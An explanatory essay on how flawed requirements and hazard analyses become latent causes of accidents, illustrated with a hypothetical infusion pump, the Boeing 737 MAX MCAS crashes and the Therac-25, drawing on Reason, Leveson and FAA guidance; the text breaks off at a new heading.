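# Flawed requirements and hazard analyses as hidden causes of accidents in automated systems

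## What is a latent condition, and how can a safety analysis become one?

Before an automated system enters service, its makers do a hazard analysis to work out how it could hurt someone. They list the system's hazards, which are states that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions, and judge what could cause each one and how bad the consequences would be. From this list they derive requirements, which state what the system must or must not do and guide its design and testing. Some accidents began during this work, years before anyone came to harm, because nobody listed a hazard or somebody rated a danger too low. A mistake in a requirement, an assumption, a hazard analysis or a risk rating is an upstream analytic error if someone made it before the system entered use. Such an error can remain in an approved document for a long time without doing any damage.

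An imaginary infusion pump can serve as an example. It is a bedside machine that pushes a drug from a syringe through a tube into a patient's vein. A nurse sets the rate, a motor drives the syringe, a sensor measures the pressure in the tube, and software controls the motor. The manufacturer sells the pump for use throughout hospitals, including in intensive care. When its engineers analysed the hazards, they worried most about overdose, which stopping the pump would prevent. They also listed "delivery stops" as a hazard, but rated it minor because they had in mind a patient on fluids or a painkiller, who would be fine until a nurse heard the alarm and restarted the pump. They therefore required the pump to stop the motor and sound an alarm within two seconds when any sensor reading leaves its permitted range.

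Four years later, an intensive care patient is receiving a drug that maintains blood pressure and wears off within minutes. The patient rolls over and briefly pinches the tube. Pressure in the tube rises, the motor stops, and the alarm sounds. The tube reopens, but the motor stays off until somebody restarts it. The nurse, who has dealt with several harmless pressure alarms that week, silences this one and finishes with another patient. By the time the nurse comes back, the patient's heart has stopped.

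### Active failures and latent conditions

The usual terms for describing accidents like this come from the psychologist James Reason. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) examined disasters including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and distinguished two ways people contribute to them. An active failure happens at the time and place of the accident and has an immediate effect. Pilots, train drivers and control room staff commit most active failures, and the nurse's delay is an example. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or regulators created earlier and that goes unnoticed until other events expose it.

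Reason first used the term "latent failures". Ten years later, in *Human error*, Reason (2000) called them latent conditions and added that the decisions behind them may be mistaken but need not be. A hospital that runs its night shift with few nurses may have made a defensible choice and still created a latent condition. Upstream analytic errors are a narrower group because each one involves a mistake.

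According to Reason, latent conditions do harm by creating circumstances at work that provoke errors, such as understaffing and time pressure, and by leaving lasting holes in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts. The mistaken rating of the pump did both. Because a stop counted as minor, the engineers had little reason to avoid unnecessary stops, and they set the pressure limit low. The nurses learned from the resulting alarms that a pressure alarm could wait. The automatic stop, which everyone regarded as a protection, was also a lasting hole in the defences.

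Reason combined the two ideas in the Swiss cheese model. A system's defences are like slices of cheese placed one behind another, with holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice seldom matters, because an accident happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Active failures open holes that usually close soon, but a latent condition can keep a hole open for years.

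Reason wrote in 1990 that in a highly protected system, the chance of one isolated act's consequences getting through every layer of defence is vanishingly small. This is reasonable to expect if the gaps in the layers have separate origins. If a system has four defences and each independently misses one dangerous situation in ten, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. But if all four rest on the same list of hazards, an error in that list can make them miss the same situations, and as many as one in ten can get past them all. The pump's stop function, its alarm, the training leaflet for nurses and the factory tests all came from people who believed that a stopped pump was safe.

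The public inquiries into two 1987 disasters, the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge and the fire at King's Cross underground station, concluded, in Reason's summary, that the people at the controls were "the inheritors of system defects". Reason also cited figures from nuclear power, where an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had assigned 387 root causes to 180 significant events reported in 1983 and 1984. Human performance problems made up 52 percent of the causes and design deficiencies 33 percent, and Reason put the share that operators initiated at about 8 percent. That share depends on how the causes are classified. It matches a single subcategory, failure to follow procedures, which made up 16 percent of the human performance problems and so about 8 percent of all causes. An analyst who also blamed operators for some of the cases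 filed under miscommunication or lack of knowledge would arrive at a larger share.

Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions because the particular form of an active failure is hard to foresee, whereas people can find and fix a latent condition before an accident. Nobody could have predicted which nurse would silence which alarm, but an engineer could have found the error in an afternoon by asking an intensive care doctor what happens when this drug stops.

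### Accidents in which every part works

In a variation of this case, the nurse hears the alarm, walks over at once from the far end of the ward, and restarts the pump after three minutes, but the patient still dies. Nobody at the bedside has made an error, and no component has broken. Much safety engineering helps little here because it is designed to find and interrupt a chain of failures.

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, retells an accident at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers of the control computer had instructions that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. It did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer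 had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow therefore stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents discharged into the atmosphere. Every component, including the software, had worked as specified.

Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Its basic unit is the constraint, a limit that the system's behaviour must respect. An accident results from inadequate control, meaning that a constraint was missing or nothing enforced it. At the reactor, water had to flow into the condenser whenever catalyst flowed into the vessel. Leveson translates this into a software requirement that the computer always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. For the pump, the constraint would be that a drug supporting blood pressure must never stop for longer than the patient can tolerate. Nobody wrote down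 this constraint or a matching requirement, such as one for the motor to restart by itself once the pressure returns to normal.

In this account, a controller needs a goal, a means of acting, a way to observe what is happening, and a model of what it controls. The pump has all four for controlling the flow in the tube, but it doesn't measure blood pressure, and nothing in its software represents a patient who depends on the drug. Leveson observes that such models can become inaccurate through poor feedback, but can also be wrong from the start if the software requirements are incorrect. Her classification of control flaws accordingly lists unidentified hazards first, then identified hazards for which the control actions are missing or ineffective, which is the category the pump belongs to.

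STAMP extends the same reasoning to the organisation that builds the system. Managers control engineers through standards and resources, and regulators control manufacturers through rules and certification. Both depend on feedback from the people they control, much of which comes from hazard analyses and test reports. Leveson cites a principle of systems theory that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. A wrong hazard analysis is like a broken gauge, because a manager who sees "delivery stops" rated as "minor" has no reason to intervene.

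Both accounts have critics, and Leveson rejects the idea of a single root cause, but the choice between them affects what an investigator finds. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* argues that the assumptions in an accident model shape how an analysis is done, and therefore its results. At the hospital, an investigator using the Swiss cheese model would ask which defences had holes and who made them, while one using STAMP would ask what limit on the pump's behaviour the patient needed and why nobody imposed it.

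### From the hazard list to the test bench

Aviation is the easiest place to see how a single early judgement spreads through a project, because the regulator has attached numbers to such judgements. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large airplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has applicants give every failure condition a severity classification, which grades its consequences and determines how much protection and proof the design needs.

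| Severity class | Typical effects | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 1 in 1,000 or less; no calculation required |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | On the order of 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | On the order of 1 in 10 million or less |
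| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | On the order of 1 in a billion or less, and never from a single failure |

Medical device makers have their own scales, but this one fits the pump well enough if we treat an hour of pumping as an hour of flight. The severity rating, a single word in a spreadsheet column, then determines how often the pump may stop. A minor rating allows one stop in every 1,000 hours, so a hospital that runs 500 pumps around the clock would see twelve stops a day while the manufacturer met its target. A stop that can kill a patient belongs in the hazardous class, which allows one in 10 million hours. At that rate, the same hospital would see a stop about once every two years and three months.

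The low rating depended on the nurse. FAA guidance similarly lets analysts count a flight crew's ability to recognise a failure and act on it as a factor that reduces the failure's effects. The agency does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, analysts may assume that the crew will carry out the corrective action satisfactorily. The applicant must first check, with pilots and human factors specialists, that crews can reasonably be expected to do so in time. If that check is weak, analysts end up treating a poorly supported assumption about human behaviour as fact.

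The error then spreads through ordinary, competent work, because each person takes the previous person's conclusion as given. The engineer who writes the requirements reads "delivery stops: minor" and looks for a safe response to the hazards rated higher, overdose and air in the tube. Stopping the motor addresses both. The designer reads the requirement and leaves out an automatic restart, since none of the documents call for uninterrupted delivery. The test engineer turns the requirement into a procedure that involves clamping the tube and timing the response. A technician clamps the tube a thousand times, and every time the motor stops and the alarm sounds within two seconds. A reviewer then traces every test to a requirement and every requirement to a hazard, and finds no gaps.

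The thousand passes show that the pump does what the requirement specifies. Engineers call checking this verification. Validation checks whether the requirement itself is complete and correct, and the FAA expects applicants to do both. A test that takes its pass mark from the requirement can only verify. If the requirement is wrong, every pass confirms the wrong behaviour, and making the pump more reliable will make it cut off the drug more consistently. To expose the error, somebody would need a pass mark from outside the chain, for example by connecting the pump to a simulated patient and watching the blood pressure instead of the motor.

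More testing of the same sort would not help. The FAA says exhaustive testing of highly integrated systems may be impossible because engineers cannot determine all the states the system might enter. The agency therefore accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for finding mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the potential effects, the more rigorous that process has to be. If the severity is rated too low, the system therefore receives less of the scrutiny that might have revealed the error.

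Leveson writes in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of lecture slides, that flawed requirements are the usual cause of software-related accidents, though she gives no count. If she is right, this pattern is common in software. Software can satisfy its specification and still be unsafe because the specified behaviour is dangerous, the specification omits something needed for safety, or the program does something extra that no requirement mentions. The pump's software has the first two of these faults. It stops the motor when it should not, as specified, and it lacks a restart because nobody specified one.

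### Four methods and what they tend to miss

Analysts have several methods for filling in the hazard list and tracing causes, and they differ in what they leave in the dark.

Analysts carry out a functional hazard assessment before the detailed work begins. They take each function of the system, ask what would happen if it failed or misbehaved, and classify the severity of the outcome, which sets the scope of all later work. The assessment tends to miss anything the analysts have neither encountered nor imagined, and the FAA says that making it complete requires experienced engineering judgement. The pump team, for example, correctly asked what would happen if delivery stopped, but had the wrong patient in mind when they answered.

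Fault tree analysis starts with an unwanted event and works backward through the combinations of failures that could produce it, joined by "and" and "or". Each tree covers only the event at its top, so even a correct tree for overdose leaves out stopped delivery. The method is also poorly suited to causes that are not failures. Leveson criticizes the many fault trees that include a box labeled "Software Fails", since software that does what its designers intended has not failed in any useful sense.

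Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, works forward from causes to effects. Analysts take one part at a time, list the ways it can fail, and follow the effects of each failure up through the system. FMEA tends to miss combinations of failures, as well as accidents in which no part fails. In the pump's FMEA, the row for a pressure sensor that reads too high would end with "motor stops, alarm sounds", and the analyst would mark it safe.

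Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method that grew out of STAMP. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers and the things they control, then look for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. They ask what happens if a controller omits a command, gives it when it should not, gives it too early or too late, or ends it too soon. For the command "run the motor", asking what happens if it ends too soon leads directly to the patient whose drug stops. But STPA covers only the losses and control relationships that the analysts include, so a team that left the patient's blood pressure out of the drawing could still miss the danger. STPA also doesn't provide the failure probabilities needed for a scale like the aviation one.

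Leveson and Thomas (2018), who develop and teach STPA, state in their handbook that in every comparison with older techniques, it found all the causal scenarios that those techniques found and many more, at lower cost. They cite workshop presentations as evidence. In one comparison, a joint project of MIT and the Japanese space agency applied STPA and fault tree analysis to an unmanned cargo spacecraft. Leveson's slides list causes that both methods found and others that only STPA found. Leveson and Thomas argue that STPA has an advantage because a search for failures will not find accidents that happen without failures, and this reasoning is sound. People with no stake in STPA would still need to test the claim that it never misses what the other techniques find.

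### "Latent failure" in aircraft certification

The FAA uses the term "latent failure", which resembles Reason's term but means something different. It defines a failure as an event that stops a component or part from working as intended, and the failure is latent if nobody detects it and no warning announces it when it occurs. If the pump had a backup buzzer that burned out without anyone noticing or any warning, that would be a latent failure. The FAA calls a latent failure significant if, together with other specific failures or events, it would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition.

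Engineers can manage faults like this with arithmetic. For significant latent failures, one method the FAA accepts is to keep the product of the failure rate and the time the fault could go unnoticed at or below 1 in 1,000. A buzzer that fails once in 100,000 hours would meet this limit if someone tested it every 100 hours. The same calculation can't be done for the mistaken severity rating, because it has no failure rate. The mistake was present in every pump from the first day, and inspecting the hardware won't reveal it.

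"Active failure" also has more than one meaning. The standards body ASTM (2024), in its practice for assessing the safety of aircraft systems, defines a failure as active if it is not latent. A buzzer that visibly breaks has therefore failed actively, even though no human act was involved. As a result, an engineer trained on certification and an investigator trained on Reason can agree on a sentence that uses the term but understand it differently.

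The FAA calls a mistake in requirements an error, and its definitions note that errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves. A search of an airplane's safety assessment for latent failures will therefore find hidden component faults and the inspections that deal with them, but not a hazard that somebody rated too low. The agency relies on development assurance, and on the judgement of the people who carry it out, to guard against that kind of mistake.

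## How did the hazard analysis of the Boeing 737 MAX go wrong?

The Boeing 737 MAX had a software function, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), that could push the airplane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing's engineers listed this hazard before the airplane entered service and tested it in a simulator. But they rated it too low, and they kept the rating after a design change made the hazard worse. The hazard led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

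### What MCAS was for and what it did

Boeing developed the MAX from an older 737 and gave it larger engines. Early tests and analysis showed that the new engines and their housings would raise the nose further when the airplane was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigators, Boeing needed MCAS for two reasons. The rules do not allow the control column to get lighter in the pilot's hands as a stall approaches, and the MAX had to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

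MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The stabilizer's angle sets the airplane's trim, which determines how hard the pilots must pull or push on the column to hold the nose where they want it. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS turned the stabilizer towards nose-down whenever the angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. A separate pair of cutout switches disconnected the electric trim, after which the pilots had to trim by hand.

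On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. According to recorder data in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose came up for takeoff. The left airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed with the right ones. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up, and about five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted them again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every activation,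 but the last few only partly. The airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On March 10, 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker started, and MCAS activated after the flaps came up. After a second activation the crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the airplane was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the electric trim was back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the airplane nosed down and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

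### The first assessment, in 2012

Boeing first assessed the hazard in late 2012, in a full-motion engineering simulator. At that time MCAS could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. The team considered what would happen if MCAS ran to that limit without cause, or if the stabilizer ran for three seconds. Pilots recovered from a runaway in level flight and from another during a tightening turn. For normal flight, Boeing classified both hazards as "major", the second lowest of its four classes. A major event should be remote, and could reduce the crew's control of the airplane or the system's redundancy, or increase the crew's workload.

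Boeing simulated the hazard with a trim input that moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Everything else in the cockpit was normal. Boeing did not simulate the faults that could make MCAS activate wrongly, such as a false angle-of-attack reading. It told investigators that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement regardless of its cause.

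This is partly reasonable, because a functional hazard assessment comes before the detailed design. But besides activating MCAS, a false angle-of-attack reading starts the stick shaker and triggers messages that the captain's and first officer's instruments disagree on airspeed and altitude. The simulator pilots had one problem with clear signs, while the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had to find the same problem among several others. The most insistent warning they received was for a stall, which pilots learn to escape by lowering the nose.

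The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor Boeing's safety assessment examined how these alerts together might affect a crew's choice of procedure. The stabilizer trim assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not mention the alerts, so a reader would have had no reason to ask about them.

### Four assumptions about pilots

The "major" rating depended on what the pilots would do. Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions, among others, and that it used them for the flight controls of all its models:

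- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve the extra force on the column, by retrimming or by changing the airplane's configuration or flight conditions.
- Crews follow the procedures they have memorised in training to deal with the failure.

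All of this was consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. The first two assumptions closely follow section 25.672 of the agency's airworthiness standards, which covers systems that automatically stabilise an airplane. Under this section, the design must let pilots initially counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal way. This is a requirement for the manufacturer to meet, but Boeing's hazard assessment used similar words as an assumption about how pilots would cope. The simulator sessions could have tested that assumption properly, but they left out the distractions.

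The assumption that pilots will retrim immediately appears almost word for word in the FAA's 2012 flight test guide, where it helps to define a "short-term" control force. The rules allow up to 75 pounds of pitch force for a short time when the pilot has both hands on the column, but only 10 pounds for a long time. The guide classifies the force after a failure as short-term because the pilot will supposedly trim it away at once. This convention determines which limit applies in a test, but it is poor evidence that a crew with a shaking column and conflicting airspeed readings will trim at once.

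The FAA's older guidance on safety assessments, from 1988, also let manufacturers assume that crews would respond correctly, partly on the condition that they showed their controls and warnings minimised crew errors. But the guidance gave no clear direction on what to do about several alerts at once. The FAA and the industry had known for years that this part of the process was weak. In 2002, ten years before Boeing did its first MCAS assessment, their joint study reported that there was no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the existing qualitative methods were not very satisfactory.

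### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Flight tests then showed that MCAS needed to move the stabilizer further at low speed. In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, decreasing to 0.65 degrees at high speed. It reviewed the hazard assessment and left the rating at "major".

According to KNKT, Boeing reasoned that the high-speed case had always been more severe and had hardly changed. Pilots in the simulator had rated the full low-speed movement as only "minor". Boeing's engineers also decided that nobody needed to fly the three-second runaway at low speed, because the stabilizer would not reach the new limit in that time.

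KNKT's report contradicts itself about the simulator work. One passage describes the low-speed test and its "minor" rating, but the analysis and findings state that Boeing never simulated a movement of 2.5 degrees. The NTSB's shorter account partly supports the first version, since it describes pilots re-evaluating the hazard in the motion simulator after the change. If the test did take place, Boeing's mistake was less crude than leaving out the new number, but it was still a mistake, because a pilot who expects a single runaway, with no other alerts, would probably find even a large one easy to correct.

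KNKT's figures show that the analysis depended much more on a quick response after Boeing raised the limit on MCAS. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees per second. With the original limit of 0.6 degrees, it would have stopped by itself after a little over two seconds, within the three seconds that Boeing allowed for a pilot to respond. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, it ran for more than nine seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face about three times as much movement as one who stopped it after three.

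Repeated activations made this much worse. The stabilizer could move 4.2 degrees nose-down in total. If the pilots corrected almost nothing in between, MCAS would need seven activations to move it that far at 0.6 degrees each, but only two at 2.5 degrees. KNKT notes that a pilot's electric trim input reset MCAS and so allowed it to activate again. The analysis relied on the pilots to retrim, but while the false reading persisted, each retrim also set MCAS to activate again after a delay.

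Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated MCAS activations while developing the airplane. They judged several to be no worse than one because they assumed that the pilots would trim out each activation before the next. Under that assumption, every activation starts from a trimmed airplane and the stabilizer movements never add up. The analysis therefore left out the scenario in which the movements do add up, which could have shown the assumption to be wrong.

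Boeing did not add the new limit to all its documents. It told the FAA's flight test staff that MCAS would do more at low speed and gave the agency an updated system description. But it did not update the safety assessment of the stabilizer system, and KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change. The FAA had also delegated part of the certification work to Boeing's own staff, and KNKT judged that the agency had not supervised them enough.

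In the same month, March 2016, Boeing began proposing that the FAA leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the list of differences pilots had to learn. It argued that the function worked in the background, that crews would not expect to encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures covered any malfunction. The FAA agreed. Most pilots had therefore never heard of MCAS, although the hazard assessment relied on them to recognise when it malfunctioned.

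### How a single sensor remained acceptable

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers. Each computer reads the sensor on its own side, and the computers alternate, so only one runs MCAS on each flight. On both accident flights, the left and right sensors gave very different readings, but MCAS did not compare them.

Because uncommanded MCAS was rated "major", Boeing did not have to carry out a failure modes and effects analysis or a fault tree analysis, which were required only for hazardous or catastrophic conditions. It drew no fault tree for uncommanded MCAS. Such a tree would have had "MCAS pushes the nose down" at the top and, directly below it, a branch with a single event, "sensor reads too high". An analysis that worked forward from the sensor could have listed the stick shaker, the disagreeing instruments and the moving stabilizer together as effects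 of one fault. KNKT concluded that Boeing could have considered having MCAS use both sensors, but that the rating did not require it.

The rating also set the permitted failure rate at one failure per 100,000 flight hours, instead of the one per 10 million for a hazardous condition. KNKT estimated that the roughly 250 MAX airplanes in service had flown 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air accident. With two sensors on each airplane, one failure in that time is one per million sensor hours. That rate is ten times the limit for a hazardous condition, though still a tenth of the limit for a major one.

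An estimate from one failure is very uncertain, however, and the longer record suggests a lower failure rate. Boeing counted 25 stick shaker activations on 737s in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, most of them caused by angle-of-attack failures. That is roughly one per 10 million hours, which is about the limit for a hazardous condition. A manufacturer with this record might have argued that one sensor was nearly good enough even for a hazardous condition. In KNKT's view, a hazardous rating generally means taking measurements from two sensors. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a single sensor.

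Boeing analysed false angle-of-attack readings when it assessed the air data system, which supplies speed and altitude. It considered the loss of one sensor followed by a false reading from the other. It judged the effect hazardous until the crew recognised the problem, but found the combination of two independent failures improbable enough to accept. This assessment did not cover how MCAS would respond to a false reading, and the MCAS assessment left out the sensor, so Boeing missed the case in which one faulty sensor disturbed the instruments and caused MCAS to move the stabilizer at the same time.

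### How quickly the pilots responded

Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that a crew would respond within three seconds. KNKT compared this assumption with the recordings from Lion Air 610 and from the same airplane's previous flight, on which a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely.

| Response | Boeing's assumption | Flight the day before | Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|---|---|
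| Pulling back on the column | Within 3 seconds | After 2 to 3 seconds | After less than 2 seconds |
| Trimming the nose back up | Promptly, until the column needs no force | Repeatedly, but not always fully | After 10 seconds at first, then 8, later more than 3; too little near the end |
| Using the cutout switches | Available but not needed | After 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations | Never |

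Both crews met the three-second assumption if it refers to the first pull on the column. They reacted to the force they felt, as pilots would, without knowing that MCAS was causing it. Pulling back on a 737's column ordinarily interrupts any electric trim that is pushing the nose down. On the MAX, Boeing had to disable that interruption while MCAS was operating, because otherwise a pilot who pulled the nose up towards a stall would have switched off the function meant to prevent the stall. The stabilizer therefore kept moving while the captain pulled.

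The three-second figure is itself open to question. FAA guidance on autopilot malfunctions, which KNKT also discusses, calls for test pilots to wait at least three seconds between recognising a failure in climb or cruise and starting to recover, so that the airplane has to tolerate a slower crew. Boeing instead assumed that a crew would respond within three seconds.

Pilots needed far longer to understand the problem than to react to it. In a 2019 presentation, Boeing explained that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, for which they had memorised a procedure that includes the cutout switches. But in these flights the movement stopped after about ten seconds, reversed when the pilots used their trim switches, and then paused for five seconds. The rattle of the stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the turning trim wheel. Even the crew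 who landed safely needed 12 activations to identify a runaway, and what they reported did not alert the next crew to it.

Boeing had reasoned that the cutout switches were available but not necessary, since pilots could hold the nose up with the column alone. This was true of a single MCAS activation. On Lion Air 610, the captain kept control for several minutes by trimming after each activation, then handed over to the first officer, who trimmed too little. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75-pound limit, and the crew could no longer hold altitude. Pilots could counter MCAS, as Boeing assumed, but Boeing had no evidence that any pilot would fully counter every activation for the whole flight.

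Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said investigators had found "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and the crews' real experience, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, and people still dispute how far those actions contributed. The finding about the assumptions does not depend on that dispute, because a hazard analysis has to hold for the crews who will fly the airplane.

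### The redesign

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated the risk to the fleet and ordered a flight manual change that added a description of the symptoms and an instruction for crews to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position. It grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash.

Boeing then changed MCAS in three ways. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more, so it would not have activated on either accident flight. It moves the stabilizer only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. It can also never move the stabilizer so far that pilots cannot compensate with the column. These changes match the first three safety issues in FAA (2022), which were the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of trim that MCAS could apply.

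Boeing also produced the analysis that the original rating had not required. It submitted fault trees for MCAS and an integrated safety assessment dated August 25, 2020, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The board, made up of experts from the FAA and other agencies who had not worked on the airplane's certification, accepted the assessment.

### Recommendations, law and new rules

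The NTSB was concerned about other airplanes too, because the FAA's process allowed any manufacturer to make the same assumptions. In September 2019 it sent the FAA seven recommendations. It asked the agency to have Boeing reassess the MAX taking all possible alerts into account, to require the same of other manufacturers wherever they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to notify foreign regulators. It also asked for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and then rules requiring manufacturers to use them. Finally, it asked for design standards for cockpit systems that show a crew which problem to deal with first, and then a requirement to install them. A month later, Sumwalt (2019), in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, told a Senate committee that the process used for the original MCAS was still in use for current and future designs.

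Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 115 directs the FAA to require a safety assessment for each significant change to an existing airliner design. The assessment must use realistic pilot response times, and the manufacturer must update it after any further significant change. These provisions address the two weakest points in the MCAS analysis, the assumed three-second pilot response and the incomplete update of 2016. In August 2024 the FAA was still implementing the section, partly by revising its guidance.

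That month the FAA also published new rules for safety assessments, which took effect on September 26, 2024. *System Safety Assessments* (2024) makes "hazardous" and "major" separate classes by regulation. It restores the explicit requirement that a single failure must not cause a catastrophe, which the FAA had inadvertently dropped from the general rule in 1970 but the industry had continued to follow. It also requires the airplane to give crews the information they need to correct an unsafe condition "in a timely manner". The rules apply to new designs, and to later versions of existing ones if the FAA considers the change significant.

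These rules alone probably would not have stopped MCAS. Boeing already distinguished between hazardous and major conditions, and the ban on single failures applies only once someone has recognised that the result could be catastrophic. An analyst who still believed that pilots would retrim at once could reach the same rating under the new rules. The requirement for timely information might have helped more, as might the FAA's accompanying guidance that manufacturers should check with pilots and human factors specialists that crews can respond as assumed.

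Another reform, in April 2024, extended the FAA's requirement for a safety management system to companies that both design and build aircraft, according to the Aircraft Electronics Association's *FAA expands applicability and revises SMS*. A safety management system is a formal process for finding and controlling hazards throughout a company's work. It could give an engineer a way to question an old rating, but it does not set a standard for testing assumptions about pilots.

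It is unclear how many of the seven recommendations the FAA has carried out by 2026. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that its 2024 rules address, but none of them dates from 2019. In one from 2014, two years before Boeing raised the MCAS limit, the NTSB asked the FAA to give its engineers guidance and training so that manufacturers would identify and justify the assumptions in safety assessments of new technology. The FAA responded with its 2024 guidance. It declined to revise section 25.672, the source of Boeing's assumptions about pilots' skill and strength, and was still discussing guidance on that section with other regulators.

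## How do hazards get left out of an analysis?

Boeing's engineers listed uncommanded MCAS activation as a hazard but rated it too low. In other accidents, engineers left out the hazard that later hurt someone, each time for plausible reasons. This happened with a radiation therapy machine in the 1980s, a self-driving test car in Arizona and, as far as the evidence goes, a robotaxi in San Francisco.

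### Therac-25: a fault tree without programming errors

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the main account, reconstructs them from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could learn only a little about how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), developed the software.

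The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours it sent a beam of electrons into the patient, and magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours it fired electrons at a target to make X-rays. This took a current about 100 times higher, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed much of their strength. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path: the magnets for electrons, the target and filter for X-rays, or a mirror that let the operator aim with ordinary light while the beam was off. The basic hazard of such a machine is that the high current comes on while the turntable is in the wrong position.

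An earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of the computer. On the Therac-25, AECL gave much of this job to the software and chose not to duplicate all the hardware protections.

In March 1983, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree. The final report listed three assumptions. The first was that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and that "any residual software errors are not included in the analysis." The second was that software does not wear out. The third was that computer errors are caused by faulty components or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

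The tree had boxes for the computer, but under these assumptions the boxes apparently covered only hardware faults. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 in a billion. Leveson and Turner found nothing in the report to justify either number.

A competent analyst could understandably have left software errors out of a fault tree. Software does not wear out, and fault tree calculations need failure rates, which engineers can estimate for parts that break at random. A programming error has no such rate because it produces the same wrong result whenever the conditions that trigger it occur, so leaving it out made the calculation simpler.

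The assumption about testing had much less support. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL later told the US Food and Drug Administration that no single test plan existed for the software.

AECL had already left out the interlocks when it made the fault tree, since the commercial machine was available in late 1982, but the analysis was a chance to notice what their absence meant. On the Therac-20, a tree that included programming errors would have joined "software gives a wrong command" and "interlock fails" with an "and", because a patient could be hurt only if both happened. On the Therac-25, the software error could hurt a patient by itself.

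### How the missing errors reached patients

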